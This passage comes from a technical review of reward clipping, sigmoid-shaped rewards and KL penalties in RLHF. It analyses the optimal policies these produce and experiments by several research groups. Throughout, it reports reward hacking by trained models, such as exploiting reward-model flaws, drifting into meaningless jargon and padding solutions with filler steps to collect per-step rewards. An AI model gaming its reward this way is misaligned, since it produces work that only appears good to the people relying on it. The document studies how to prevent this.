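With four minibatches, it can move by at most half the clipping threshold. Smaller minibatches confine the damage to fewer responses but make each gradient noisier. The calculation treats the critic's parameters as fixed between minibatches, but they change in real training. Zheng and colleagues saw little difference between runs with different gradient-clipping settings.

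Large policy updates may also be rare in some RLHF runs, leaving few for reward clipping to prevent. In the RLHF runs in *Back to Basics* (2024), ratio clipping was active less than 5% of the time on average. Switching it off, along with clipping for the critic, made no meaningful difference to learning.

Methods without a critic avoid part of the problem. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average. Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they used GRPO with groups of five, and they suggest this was because GRPO has no critic. But GRPO also divides each score's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, which keeps every advantage between −2 and 2 in a group of five. These bounded advantages could also explain the result.

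### Two theorems about variance

Fu and colleagues support their argument for bounded rewards with two theorems. One concerns the return, which is the total reward still to come from a given token, with later rewards discounted by γ. If every token's reward is between −1 and 1 and γ is below 1, the return can't be larger in size than

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

A quantity confined to an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4. Here the width is 2/(1 − γ), which gives

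Var(return) ≤ 1 / (1 − γ)²

This bound is very loose. At γ = 0.99 it is 10,000. The theorem excludes γ = 1, where the formula would be infinite, but Fu and colleagues used γ = 1 in their experiments.

Without a KL penalty, the return from every token is the final reward. A sigmoid keeps this reward between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 0.25. Clipping at ±5 limits the variance to 25. Clipping also never moves two scores further apart, so it can't increase the variance of the score.

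The KL penalty complicates this because it depends on the logarithm of a probability ratio, which can be arbitrarily large. Fu and colleagues assume a KL coefficient small enough to keep every token's reward within the limits. With their coefficient of 0.005, a token before the last would need a log-ratio of 200 to break the assumption, which is very unlikely. But hundreds of small penalties can add up over a long response, so bounding the score doesn't tightly bound the return that the critic predicts.

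The other theorem concerns noise in the policy's gradient. Suppose a person compares the policy's response with a reference response, and the policy gets a reward of 1 if the person prefers its response and 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability p that the reward is 1 equals Fu and colleagues' sigmoid reward.

Training could use either the person's answer or p as the reward. Both lead to the same update on average, but p removes the noise from individual answers. If p is 0.7 for a response, that noise has a variance of 0.21. Fu and colleagues prove that p has the lowest variance of any reward whose average for each response is p.

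The theorem supports using the probability instead of a random answer drawn from it, but it doesn't support preferring the sigmoid to a raw or clipped score. Those scores have different averages from the sigmoid, so they train the policy towards different targets. The same proof would show that the raw score has lower variance than any noisy reward that averages to it. The theorem also describes a policy-gradient method that is simpler than PPO and has no critic.

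*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) notes that there is comparatively little theory on how PPO behaves over a finite RLHF run. Its own guarantees assume a fixed reward model and do not cover language-model fine-tuning in general.

### What the critic-loss curves show

Fu and colleagues also compared training losses in PPO runs with and without their sigmoid reward. The critic's loss was smaller and steadier with the sigmoid, and they attribute this to the bounded reward.

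A smaller loss was likely even if the critic was no better, because squared error depends on the units of the reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, a critic that always predicted 0.5 would have an average squared error of at most 0.25. With raw scores that have a standard deviation of 2, even the best constant prediction would have an average squared error of 4. Explained variance would be a fairer comparison, because changing the units doesn't affect it.

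The sigmoid run also ended with a much higher win rate. Less over-optimisation, a better critic or both could explain this, but the loss curves don't show which.

### Reward clipping in simulated robotics

Developers were clipping rewards in PPO before they used PPO for RLHF. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues identified nine details in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the original PPO paper barely described or left out. One was clipping rewards, usually to ±5 or ±10. They trained simulated robots to move in three tasks, and standard PPO did better on all three than a version without these details. On Walker2d, for example, the average reward was 3,292 with them and 2,735 without.

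This doesn't show that reward clipping helped, because the comparison removed all the extras together. Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power to test only four of them in every combination, and reward clipping wasn't one of the four.

Engstrom and colleagues' experiments don't establish that reward clipping can be ineffective or even harmful in traditional reinforcement learning, although Zheng and colleagues cite their work for that view. When Engstrom and colleagues searched for good settings for a version of PPO without ratio clipping, the settings they chose included reward clipping on all three tasks. The limits were ±2.5, ±10 and ±30, which suggests that a good limit depends on the task.

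### The PPO-max experiments

Zheng and colleagues provide early evidence from RLHF itself. They were looking for a stable combination of PPO settings, which they called PPO-max. Most of their tests used a subset of their Chinese data, with the same 7-billion-parameter model and batch sizes as their plain PPO run. They stopped these runs once they could compare the methods.

Dividing the scores by their running standard deviation made little difference, although Engstrom and colleagues had found a similar kind of scaling important. Zheng and colleagues then normalised the scores and clipped them at several thresholds. The runs looked similar early on, but the policies with wider thresholds later moved further from the reference model and reached higher proxy rewards.

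The clipped runs were steadier than plain PPO, but the measures of drift kept rising even with a threshold of 0.3 standard deviations. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the policy would probably fall into the same fixed patterns if training continued. This threshold is so strict that, if the scores followed a normal distribution, about three-quarters of them would reach one of the limits.

These results are weak evidence for the argument about the critic. The plain PPO run failed through over-optimisation, and its training losses had converged smoothly. Clipping may have slowed the drift simply because the policy had less to gain from very high scores. Clipping the advantages had a similar effect, although it leaves the critic's training targets unchanged.

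Adding a KL penalty worked better. It corrected the drift later in training, and responses improved while the policy stayed very close to the reference model. Of the constraints tested, only penalties based on KL or entropy (a measure of how varied the policy's choices are) gave lasting stability. The entropy penalty was hard to tune, and changing one of its thresholds by 10% made training fail.

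The final PPO-max recipe remained stable for 10,000 steps. It combined reward normalisation and clipping with the KL penalty, a critic trained in advance, clipping of gradients and the critic's loss, and some continued training on ordinary text. The combination worked, but we can't tell from this run how much the KL penalty or reward clipping contributed.

People also preferred the resulting models to the supervised ones. For the English model, they preferred the PPO-max response on 62% of the harmlessness prompts and the supervised response on 5%, with the rest tied. On the helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%. Zheng and colleagues did not report a similar comparison between clipped and unclipped training.

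They recommend clipping rewards loosely and using other constraints to control the policy. The proxy reward did not reliably track quality, so finding the best clipping limit would require people to evaluate many separate runs.

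## How a cap on the reward changes what the policy is trained towards

Clipping the reward also changes the objective, so even with a perfect critic and smooth updates, a run with clipped rewards is trained towards a different policy than a run with raw scores. For the KL-penalised objective, we can write that policy exactly, which shows what a cap on the score does and does not prevent.

### The policy that maximises the objective

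For a single prompt x, the optimal policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives this for any reward function. The formula implies that r = β log(π* / π_ref) + β log Z, and substituting this for the score in the objective gives

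E[r] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

It is often easier to compare two responses, a and b, because Z cancels:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ] · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

A one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds by about 7.4 when β is 0.5, and by about 485 million when β is 0.05. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a belief update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

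PPO may stop well short of this optimum. By the identity above, the resulting loss is β times the KL divergence from π*. With β at 0.05, a policy 20 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) from the optimum loses only one point of reward. The formula therefore describes the direction of training better than its end point.

### Responses at the cap keep their reference proportions

Since the formula holds for any reward function, it holds for a clipped one:

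π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( clip(r(x, y), −c, c) / β )

Suppose the cap is 5 and two responses score 6 and 12. Both get the factor exp(5/β), so their odds relative to each other are the same as under the reference model. If those odds shift during training, the KL penalty pulls them back, because the clipped reward is the same for both responses and does not oppose it.

The policy can still gain reward by improving responses that score below the cap. If the KL coefficient β is very small, the optimal policy is the reference model restricted to responses that reach the cap. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove a similar result for a different constraint. They show that when the policy may move far enough from the reference model, the best policy is the reference model restricted to the highest-scoring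 responses. They regard ties for the highest score as rare when scores are continuous, but clipping makes them common because every response that reaches the cap gets the same score.

Each prompt also has its own optimal policy. If every plausible response to an easy prompt scores above 5, the cap gives them all the same reward, and the optimal policy for that prompt is the reference model. The lower limit matters less because, with β at 0.05, a response scoring −5 is already so unlikely compared with one scoring 0 that distinguishing it from a response scoring −7 would barely change the optimal policy.

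All of this assumes a fixed clipping interval. If the interval moves up with the policy's recent scores, the optimum changes too, and responses that previously received the same capped reward can receive different rewards again.

### How far the optimum can be from the reference model

Suppose all rewards lie in an interval of width W. The reference model has a KL of zero from itself, so its objective is simply its average reward. The optimum must do at least as well, which means that its KL penalty can't exceed its gain in reward. The gain is at most W, so

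KL( π* ‖ π_ref ) ≤ W / β

The same argument covers any policy that beats the reference model on the objective, even one that is far from optimal.

A second bound is tighter when the penalty is strong. Let t = 1/β, and imagine raising t from zero, where the optimum is the reference model. Differentiating the KL of the optimum shows that it grows at the rate t · Var(r), where the variance is that of the reward under the current optimum. Because the rewards span at most W, that variance is at most W²/4. Adding up the growth from 0 to 1/β gives

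KL( π* ‖ π_ref ) ≤ (W / β)² / 8

This bound is familiar from differential privacy, which limits how much an algorithm's output can reveal about one person's data. *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism* presents a proof for a method that, like π*, picks outputs with probabilities that grow exponentially with their scores. Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, found the exact worst case. With w = W/β, it is

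w / (eʷ − 1) + log( (eʷ − 1) / w ) − 1

The table gives all three bounds, in nats.

| Reward | β | W/β | (W/β)²/8 | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped at ±5 | 0.05 | 200 | 5,000 | 194 |
| Sigmoid | 0.05 | 20 | 50 | 16 |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

A limit of 200 nats barely constrains the policy. Best-of-n sampling moves about log n nats from the reference model, so it would need roughly 500 million samples per prompt to reach 20 nats and about 10⁸⁷ to reach 200. The over-optimised run from Huang and colleagues had a KL of about 85 at the same β, which is well below the clipped reward's limit of 200 but far above the sigmoid's limit of 20.

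The sigmoid's advantage in this table comes entirely from its narrower range. Clipping at ±5 with β at 0.5 gives the same limit of 20 nats. With β at 0.01, which Fu and colleagues used in some runs, the sigmoid's limit would be 100 nats.

These bounds don't account for how often the reference model reaches the cap. If it does so with probability m, the KL of the optimum can't exceed −log m for any β, because that is the KL of the reference model restricted to capped responses. With one response in 1,000 at the cap, the limit is 6.9 nats. A cap can therefore keep the optimum close to the reference model even when W/β is 200, but it doesn't stop PPO from moving further away. If the reference model's scores average 0, a policy that always reaches a cap of 5 could drift almost 100 nats at β = 0.05 and still score higher than the reference model on the objective.

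### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. One is ordinary, one is good, and one exploits a flaw in the reward model. The reference model almost never generates the third.

| Response | Reference probability | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Good | 0.0999 | 4 | 4 |
| Exploit | 0.0001 | 9 | −2 |

With β at 0.5, multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) gives weights of about 6.7, 298 and 6,566. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the optimal policy's probabilities without a cap. Capping the reward at 4 reduces the exploit's weight from about 6,566 to 0.3 and doesn't change the other two.

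| Policy | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 1.3 | 0 |
| Optimum, no cap | 0.1% | 4.3% | 95.6% | −1.7 | 8.7 |
| Optimum, cap at 4 | 2.2% | 97.7% | 0.1% | 3.9 | 2.1 |

The good response is 999 times as likely as the exploit under both the reference model and the capped optimum. The exploit still becomes about ten times as common as it was under the reference model, because the probability of every response at the cap rises by the same factor. If the reward model had given the exploit the correct score of −2, the exploit would have almost disappeared.

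Such an error is hard to notice before training. On the reference model's own responses, the average score exceeds the average true value by only 0.001, and a sample of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing no exploit. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar example with many rare bad responses in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. They recommend collecting expert labels on responses that an optimised policy might favour, and using the labels to correct the reward before training. In their experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), this reduced reward hacking, while labelling samples from the original model did not.

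The way reward models learn can give rare responses extreme scores. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) describes three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first and second 1,000 times, but the first and third only once. The third has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, and if it wins, the usual loss keeps falling as its score rises towards infinity. Real reward models share parameters across responses and usually train for a single epoch, so their scores stay finite, but a rarely compared response can still get a very high score.

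### Two ways the cap fails

The cap at 4 works in the example because it falls exactly at the good response's score. The exploit gets a larger share than the good response only if it scores more than β · log 999, or about 3.5 points, higher, so any cap above 7.5 would allow this. With a cap at 8, the exploit's share is still 74%. If its raw score were 7.8 instead of 9, a cap at 8 wouldn't affect it. Its share would be 66%, and the average true value would be about 0, well below the reference model's 1.3.

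A weaker KL penalty makes this easier. When β is 0.05, the exploit needs a lead of only 0.35 points. If the good response scored 3.5 and the exploit 3.9, both below the cap of 4, the optimal policy would put 75% of its probability on the exploit.

The other failure appears if the response that scores 9 is actually excellent and has a true value of 9. Without a cap, the optimal policy now has an average true value of 8.8. With the cap at 4, the rewards are the same as before, so the policy is also the same. It writes the excellent response 0.1% of the time, and its average true value is 3.9. Clipping uses only the score, so it can't distinguish between the two cases.

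The sigmoid still gives higher scores slightly more reward, so it fails differently from a hard cap. If it is centred on the ordinary response's score, the good response has a reward of 0.953 and the exploit 0.9997. With β at 0.05, this gap multiplies the exploit's odds by only 2.6, and the good response's share is 99.6%. With β at 0.005, the same gap multiplies the odds by about 12,000, and the exploit's share is 92%. Under a hard cap at 4, the good response would remain 999 times as likely as the exploit at either setting. A bounded reward therefore doesn't ensure a safe optimum if it still rises slightly towards the exploit and the penalty is weak.

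IPO trains directly on preferences. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) explains that it maximises the probability that the policy's response is preferred to a sampled one, minus a KL penalty. Its reward also lies between 0 and 1, and its limit again depends on the strength of the penalty.

### An early argument for capping rewards

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) considered capping as a defence against reward hacking before RLHF was common for language models. It notes that a learned reward function with many inputs may have extremely high values in some direction, which a system could find and exploit. A cap on the maximum reward is one of about ten possible remedies it lists. It suggests that a cap may sometimes be enough, because it prevents strategies that are very unlikely but earn an extremely high reward. The exploit that scores 9 is such a strategy.

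The paper also gives the counterexample of a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess, and so might close its eyes. This earns the same reward as being in a clean office, so any cap low enough to discourage it would discourage cleaning too. A language model can do something similar by inventing a plausible answer that the reward model scores the same as a correct one. Training can favour the invented answer without its score being unusual, especially if a correct answer is harder to produce.

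The paper also cautions that developers may need to cap the total reward instead of the reward at each step. Standard RLHF largely avoids this problem because the reward model scores each response once. If it scored every sentence separately, the policy could still collect more reward by writing more sentences, even with a cap on each score.

### What bounding the reward does for heavy-tailed errors

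Kwa and colleagues give a stronger reason to bound rewards. Scores are heavy-tailed if their probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL from the reference model. They call the resulting failure catastrophic Goodhart.

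The proof constructs such a policy by making scores above t slightly more common, so that they occur with probability c/t. Each is worth at least t, so together they add about c points or more to the average. The KL cost is at most about

(c / t) · log( 1 / P(score > t) )

For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t increases. Suppose the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³ (for t above 1), and let c be 10. When t is 1,000, the policy produces extreme responses 1% of the time, which raises its average score by about 15 points with a KL of 0.15. When t is a million, it produces them once in 100,000 responses, and the gain is the same but the KL is only 0.0003. If the tail were exponential instead, with probability e^(−t), the logarithm would equal t and the KL would stay near c nats however large t became.

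Almost all of this policy's responses are the same as the reference model's. If true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference model also has nearly the same average true value, so the extra score is all error. The formula for π* also fails here, because Z is infinite at every β and no optimum exists.

A language model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so its scores have a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count scores as effectively heavy-tailed if they follow a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values. A maximum score of a million would not help much, for the same reason that a W/β of 200 doesn't.

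A tight bound does rule out the construction. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, a policy's average reward can exceed the reference model's by at most

W · √( KL / 2 )

With rewards clipped at ±5, a policy with a KL of 0.0003 can raise its average reward by at most 0.12 points. This limit requires bounding each response's score before averaging, as ordinary reward clipping does. Kwa and colleagues show that applying a sigmoid to the average score instead would be worse. Once the average is high, raising it further adds almost nothing, so the best policies reduce their KL and keep only the rare extreme responses.

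Bounding the proxy doesn't guarantee any gain in true value. When β is small, the optimal policy under the clipped reward is the reference model restricted to responses that score at least c. Kwa and colleagues analyse this kind of selection, treating the score as true value plus an independent error. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to the reference model's, because nearly every response that passes does so through a large error. A very high cap therefore gives almost no gain. A lower cap can do better, because responses with higher true value are more likely to pass, but a cap so low that every response passes leaves the policy the same as the reference model. If the error has very light tails and true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold keeps improving the average true value.

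The assumption that error and true value are independent is doubtful in practice. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between them could explain why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed. They also give a light-tailed example in which the reward model makes errors only on responses of middling quality, so selecting for very high scores selects middling responses.

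They searched a real reward model for extreme scores and did not find an exploit like the one in the proof. The best token sequence scored only about 2.2 and was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. They did not search every sequence, so stronger attacks may exist.

Clipping can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits and losses are heavy-tailed. Clipping its rewards would remove its incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

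Zhang and colleagues leave the reward unbounded and replace the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily. In one version, the optimal policy weights each response by its score minus a threshold, or by zero if the score is below the threshold, so weight grows linearly with score instead of exponentially. In the three-response example, a threshold of 1 would give the exploit, which scores 9, about 0.3% and the good response the rest. The response that scores 9 would get the same 0.3% even if it were truly excellent. Zhang and colleagues prove that penalties of this family keep the average proxy reward finite at a fixed divergence for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores.

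## Whether bounding the reward reduces over-optimisation in experiments

Testing whether bounding helps requires training past the point where the raw score stops tracking quality, and measuring quality with something other than the reward model. Fu and colleagues did both when they compared several bounding methods under PPO.

The main policy was Gemma2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 33,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The experiments also used Llama3-8B and a second dataset, HH-RLHF, which contains dialogues. The reward model agreed with the labels on about 70% of test pairs. At ten points during one pass over the prompts, the language model DeepSeek-V3 compared the policy's responses with the supervised model's. It judged each pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the response shown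 first.

Fu and colleagues tuned the training settings to make the proxy reward grow continuously, so their runs test over-optimisation rather than instability. By the end, the policy trained on raw scores was writing nonsense. For example, it answered a request for slides on chip design in aerospace with ornate, meaningless jargon.

### A fixed ceiling

Capping the reward at 5, the simplest bound tested, raised the win rate and lowered the proxy reward compared with training on raw scores. Lower caps had a stronger effect.

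The ceiling of 5 may have worked because it sits just below the level at which the proxy reward becomes misleading, which removes the incentive to go higher. Under four of the other treatments (raw scores, normalised scores, scores clipped to a moving interval and a log-sigmoid), the win rate began to fall once the proxy reward reached about 6. Under min-max scaling and the centred sigmoid, the proxy reward never passed 6 during the first pass, and the win rate held up.

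The ceiling of 6 is specific to this reward model. Fu and colleagues found it by watching the win rate, so a developer with a different reward model would need similar measurements before choosing a ceiling. They report the ceiling runs only as training curves and left them out of their benchmark results, although a fixed ceiling is the closest of their methods to ordinary reward clipping.

### The end of the run and the best checkpoint

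Fu and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test prompts, again with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The table gives length-controlled win rates against the supervised model, which are adjusted because judges tend to favour longer answers. The middle column is for the policy at the end of the pass, and the last column is for the checkpoint with the highest win rate on their own test set. The last column's figures come from an earlier version of the paper, and the revised version leaves them out.

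| Reward used in PPO | End of run (%) | Best checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 70.5 |
| Normalised by running mean and deviation | 0.0 | 69.9 |
| Clipped to running mean ± one deviation | 0.0 | 70.6 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 72.2 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8 | 69.4 |

In these runs, bounding the reward kept the policy good for longer but made little difference to the quality of the best checkpoint. Plain PPO also produced a policy that won about 70% of comparisons, but further training made it useless. With a bounded reward, the policy was still much better than the supervised model at the end of the run.

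The small differences in the last column are probably noise. The centred sigmoid scored 1.4 points higher at the end of the run than at the checkpoint selected as its best, so selecting a checkpoint on one set of prompts did not reliably find the best one for another. The test set used for selection had at most 256 prompts, which gives a win rate of 70% a standard error of almost 3 points. The table also doesn't include variation between random seeds. These limitations make the sigmoid's 3.8-point lead over min-max scaling uncertain, but they don't affect the gap between 0% and 70%.

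Fu and colleagues attribute the equal peaks to shaped and raw rewards having the same optimal policy. This generally fails with a KL penalty, because changing the gaps between scores changes the optimal policy. A simpler explanation is that all the runs improved in similar ways while the scores were still reliable, and differed only in how far optimisation went afterwards.

A developer who could evaluate checkpoints often would have got about the same policy by stopping early as by using the sigmoid. Bounding is more useful when evaluations are expensive or infrequent, because it makes the choice of stopping point matter less.

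Bounding the reward did not remove the need to stop training early, however. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass over the prompts (not a second PPO epoch), the win rate fell under min-max scaling but not under the sigmoid. On Llama3-8B with HH-RLHF, the policy trained with the sigmoid still over-optimised late in the first pass, after its win rate had stayed above 60% from about step 10,000 to step 30,000.

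### Why the moving interval failed

Clipping to the running mean plus or minus one standard deviation did no better than using raw scores, probably because the interval rose along with the policy's scores. For example, once the average score had reached 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the upper limit would be 6.5. A response scoring 6.5 would then still receive a higher reward than one scoring 6, even though higher scores in that range no longer meant better responses. Under a fixed ceiling of 5, both would receive the same reward. This explanation is an inference from the formulas and the curves. Repeating the run with the interval fixed at its starting position would test it.

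Min-max scaling doesn't flatten any part of the reward range, so it probably worked by strengthening the KL penalty relative to the score. If the scores spanned 20 points, dividing them by 20 and using a KL coefficient of 0.005 would give the same optimal policy as using raw scores with a coefficient of 0.1. Normalising by the standard deviation divides the scores by a much smaller number, so it strengthens the penalty less, which would explain why it failed.

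Raising the KL coefficient directly had a similar benefit. When Fu and colleagues increased it to 0.1 with raw scores, the win rate rose and the proxy reward fell to about the same level as with the centred sigmoid. The sigmoid still had the higher win rate, which suggests that its shape helped beyond the effect of a stronger penalty, although a single alternative coefficient is weak evidence.

### Where the curve flattens

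A bounded reward can still lead to over-optimisation if it flattens too late. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid shifted so that its midpoint lay three points above the reference response:

σ( 3(r − r_ref − 3) )

This function also stays between 0 and 1. It gives almost no reward for early improvements and rises fastest at scores well above the reference. The policy trained with it learned slowly at first and over-optimised later.

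The sigmoid did much worse when it was not centred using a reference response, presumably because the reward model's arbitrary offset then determines where on the curve the policy starts. One reference response per prompt was enough to fix this, and using ten made little difference.

Fu and colleagues also compared the judge's win rates with the centred sigmoid, which estimates how often the policy's response would beat the reference. The two matched fairly well up to an estimate of about 0.8, after which the win rate dropped suddenly. For a single response, 0.8 corresponds to a reward only about 1.4 points above the reference's, so the reward model became unreliable well before its scores looked extreme.

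### The log-sigmoid at matched KL

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, separated the effect of a bound from that of a stronger KL penalty by training policies at many coefficients and comparing those that had moved equally far from the supervised model. They replaced the score with

u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) )

The formula follows from a definition of what training should achieve. Call a response good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Wang and colleagues wanted a policy that reweights the supervised model's responses by the probability of this, which the centred sigmoid estimates:

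π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β)

The optimal policy for any reward u is proportional to π_ref · exp(u/β). The two expressions match when u is log P(good), the formula above.

This log-sigmoid reward is nearly linear far below the reference score and flattens above it. If two responses would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, then with β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second against the first by about 10, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies them by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart, so a tenfold shift would mostly amplify the model's errors.

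The experiments applied the method with PPO to a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, using a reward model of 220 million parameters. For helpfulness, the reference score was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the supervised model's scores on the same prompt. For harmlessness, it was based on the scores of stock refusals such as "I can't answer that".

At every KL compared, the log-sigmoid led to a higher win rate than the raw score, according to two separate judges. Changing the shape of the reward therefore seems to have raised the curve of win rate against KL. The KL penalty brought no such improvement at a given KL in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments.

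Policies trained with the log-sigmoid also produced fewer of the response patterns that the reward models scored highly. Training on raw helpfulness scores made the policy format more of its answers as lists, and training on raw harmlessness scores made it tell more users to consult a therapist, doctor or other professional. Both patterns were much less common with the log-sigmoid. At a similar KL, the log-sigmoid policies gave fewer responses with very high scores and fewer with very low ones.

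One judge may have favoured the method. It was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons, so it could share errors that came from the data. For helpfulness, it also counted a response as a win if it beat the 85th percentile of the supervised model's responses, the point where the training reward starts to flatten. The other judge, a larger PaLM 2 model, compared the policy's responses with random ones from the supervised model, so its agreement is stronger evidence.

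Centring and the log-sigmoid worked only when used together. Centring alone, which subtracts the reference score, made no difference, as expected, since it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero gave worse results than using the raw scores.

### Why the same formula did badly elsewhere

The log-sigmoid finished at 47.6% in Fu and colleagues' comparison, below the supervised model. A weaker KL penalty may explain much of this. Fu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.005, while the lowest that Wang and colleagues used for a single log-sigmoid reward was about 0.02. The reward models also differed, so this fourfold gap is only a rough measure of how much weaker the penalty was.

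The choice of reference score also matters. Well above the reference, the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid both have a slope of about e^(−z), where z is the score minus the reference score. Fu and colleagues centred the sigmoid on ordinary reference responses but the log-sigmoid on the 85th percentile. If the 85th percentile was 1.5 points above the sigmoid's reference, the log-sigmoid would be about 4.5 times as steep at high scores. With a weak penalty, that could be enough for the policy to keep increasing its score.

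### Adding several rewards together

When developers add several rewards together, capping each one also keeps a very high score on one from making up for a poor score on another. Suppose one response would beat its references 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another would do so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same total, so training on the sum would not favour either. If the two judgements are independent, the balanced response is good on both counts 81% of the time and the uneven one about 45%. Adding the log-sigmoids of the scores, which caps each one, favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 when β is 1.

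When Wang and colleagues ran PPO with both rewards, adding the raw scores gave worse results as the KL grew large, and the transformed rewards did far better at large KL. The transformed rewards also did better in best-of-n sampling, which involves no critic and no training, so part of the benefit comes from how the rewards combine rather than from steadier optimisation.

### When the policy exploits a sum of small rewards

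Capping each score does not prevent over-optimisation if the policy can collect an unlimited number of scores. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied this by training models on mathematics with PPO and two rewards. One gave 5 points for a correct final answer. The other came from a process reward model, which scores the correctness of each step in a solution, up to a maximum of 1 per step.

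The policy learned to increase its total reward by adding steps. In one example, it began with short, vague steps such as "Solve", which scored above 0.9, then added steps containing only a single word or an emoji, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The total reward reached 146. No single score was extreme, so capping the reward for each step would not have prevented this over-optimisation.

Gao, Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Their "Clip" subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and removes anything positive:

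min( r − η, 0 )

With the reward min(r, η) − η, steps that score at least η get zero and lower-scoring steps get a negative reward, so adding steps can never increase the total. Without the subtraction, every extra step would still add reward. The "Delta" method gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step gets its full score and the last step gets nothing. These rewards sum to the score of the first step.

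For example, if a model adds ten filler steps that score 0.2 each to a solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the raw total rises from 2.6 to 4.6. With Clip and a threshold of 0.5, the total falls from 0 to −3. With Delta, it stays at 0.9.

The table gives their results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy is measured on answers generated by choosing the most likely token at each step.

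| Training reward | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9 |
| Correct answer only | 30.6 |
| Correct answer + raw step scores | 11.2 |
| Correct answer + normalised step scores | 29.7, later 12.4 |
| Correct answer + Clip | 30.3 |
| Correct answer + Delta | 30.7 |
| Correct answer + Clip and Delta | 31.4 |

Training with raw step scores more than halved the starting model's accuracy within one pass over the training questions. Normalising the scores only delayed the fall, and it also failed to help in Fu and colleagues' runs. Bounding here mainly made a harmful reward safe to include. Clip and Delta prevented the damage, but the best combination beat the correct-answer reward by less than one point. Across six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, adding the combined step rewards usually improved on the correct-answer reward alone.

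### Larger models and training without a critic

These results would matter less today if over-optimisation depended on the critic, because many models are now trained without one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes GRPO, which has no critic, and its variants as a standard part of post-training. Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking with GRPO in Gemma2-2B runs. The win rate did fall late in those runs, but the proxy reward fell with it, which looks more like a training collapse than over-optimisation.

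The revised version of the paper adds runs on four models of up to 9 billion parameters. In these runs, GRPO shows reward hacking on Llama3.1-8B and, more mildly, on Gemma2-9B. Removing the critic therefore does not reliably prevent reward hacking, and the earlier result may have been specific to the smaller model.

GRPO also limits which kinds of bounding can help. It rescales each group's rewards and applies the KL penalty separately, so min-max scaling changes neither the advantages nor the relative strength of the penalty. As expected, raw, normalised and min-max rewards gave similar curves in the Gemma2-2B runs. The centred sigmoid does change the advantages, but it performed only slightly better before the collapse.

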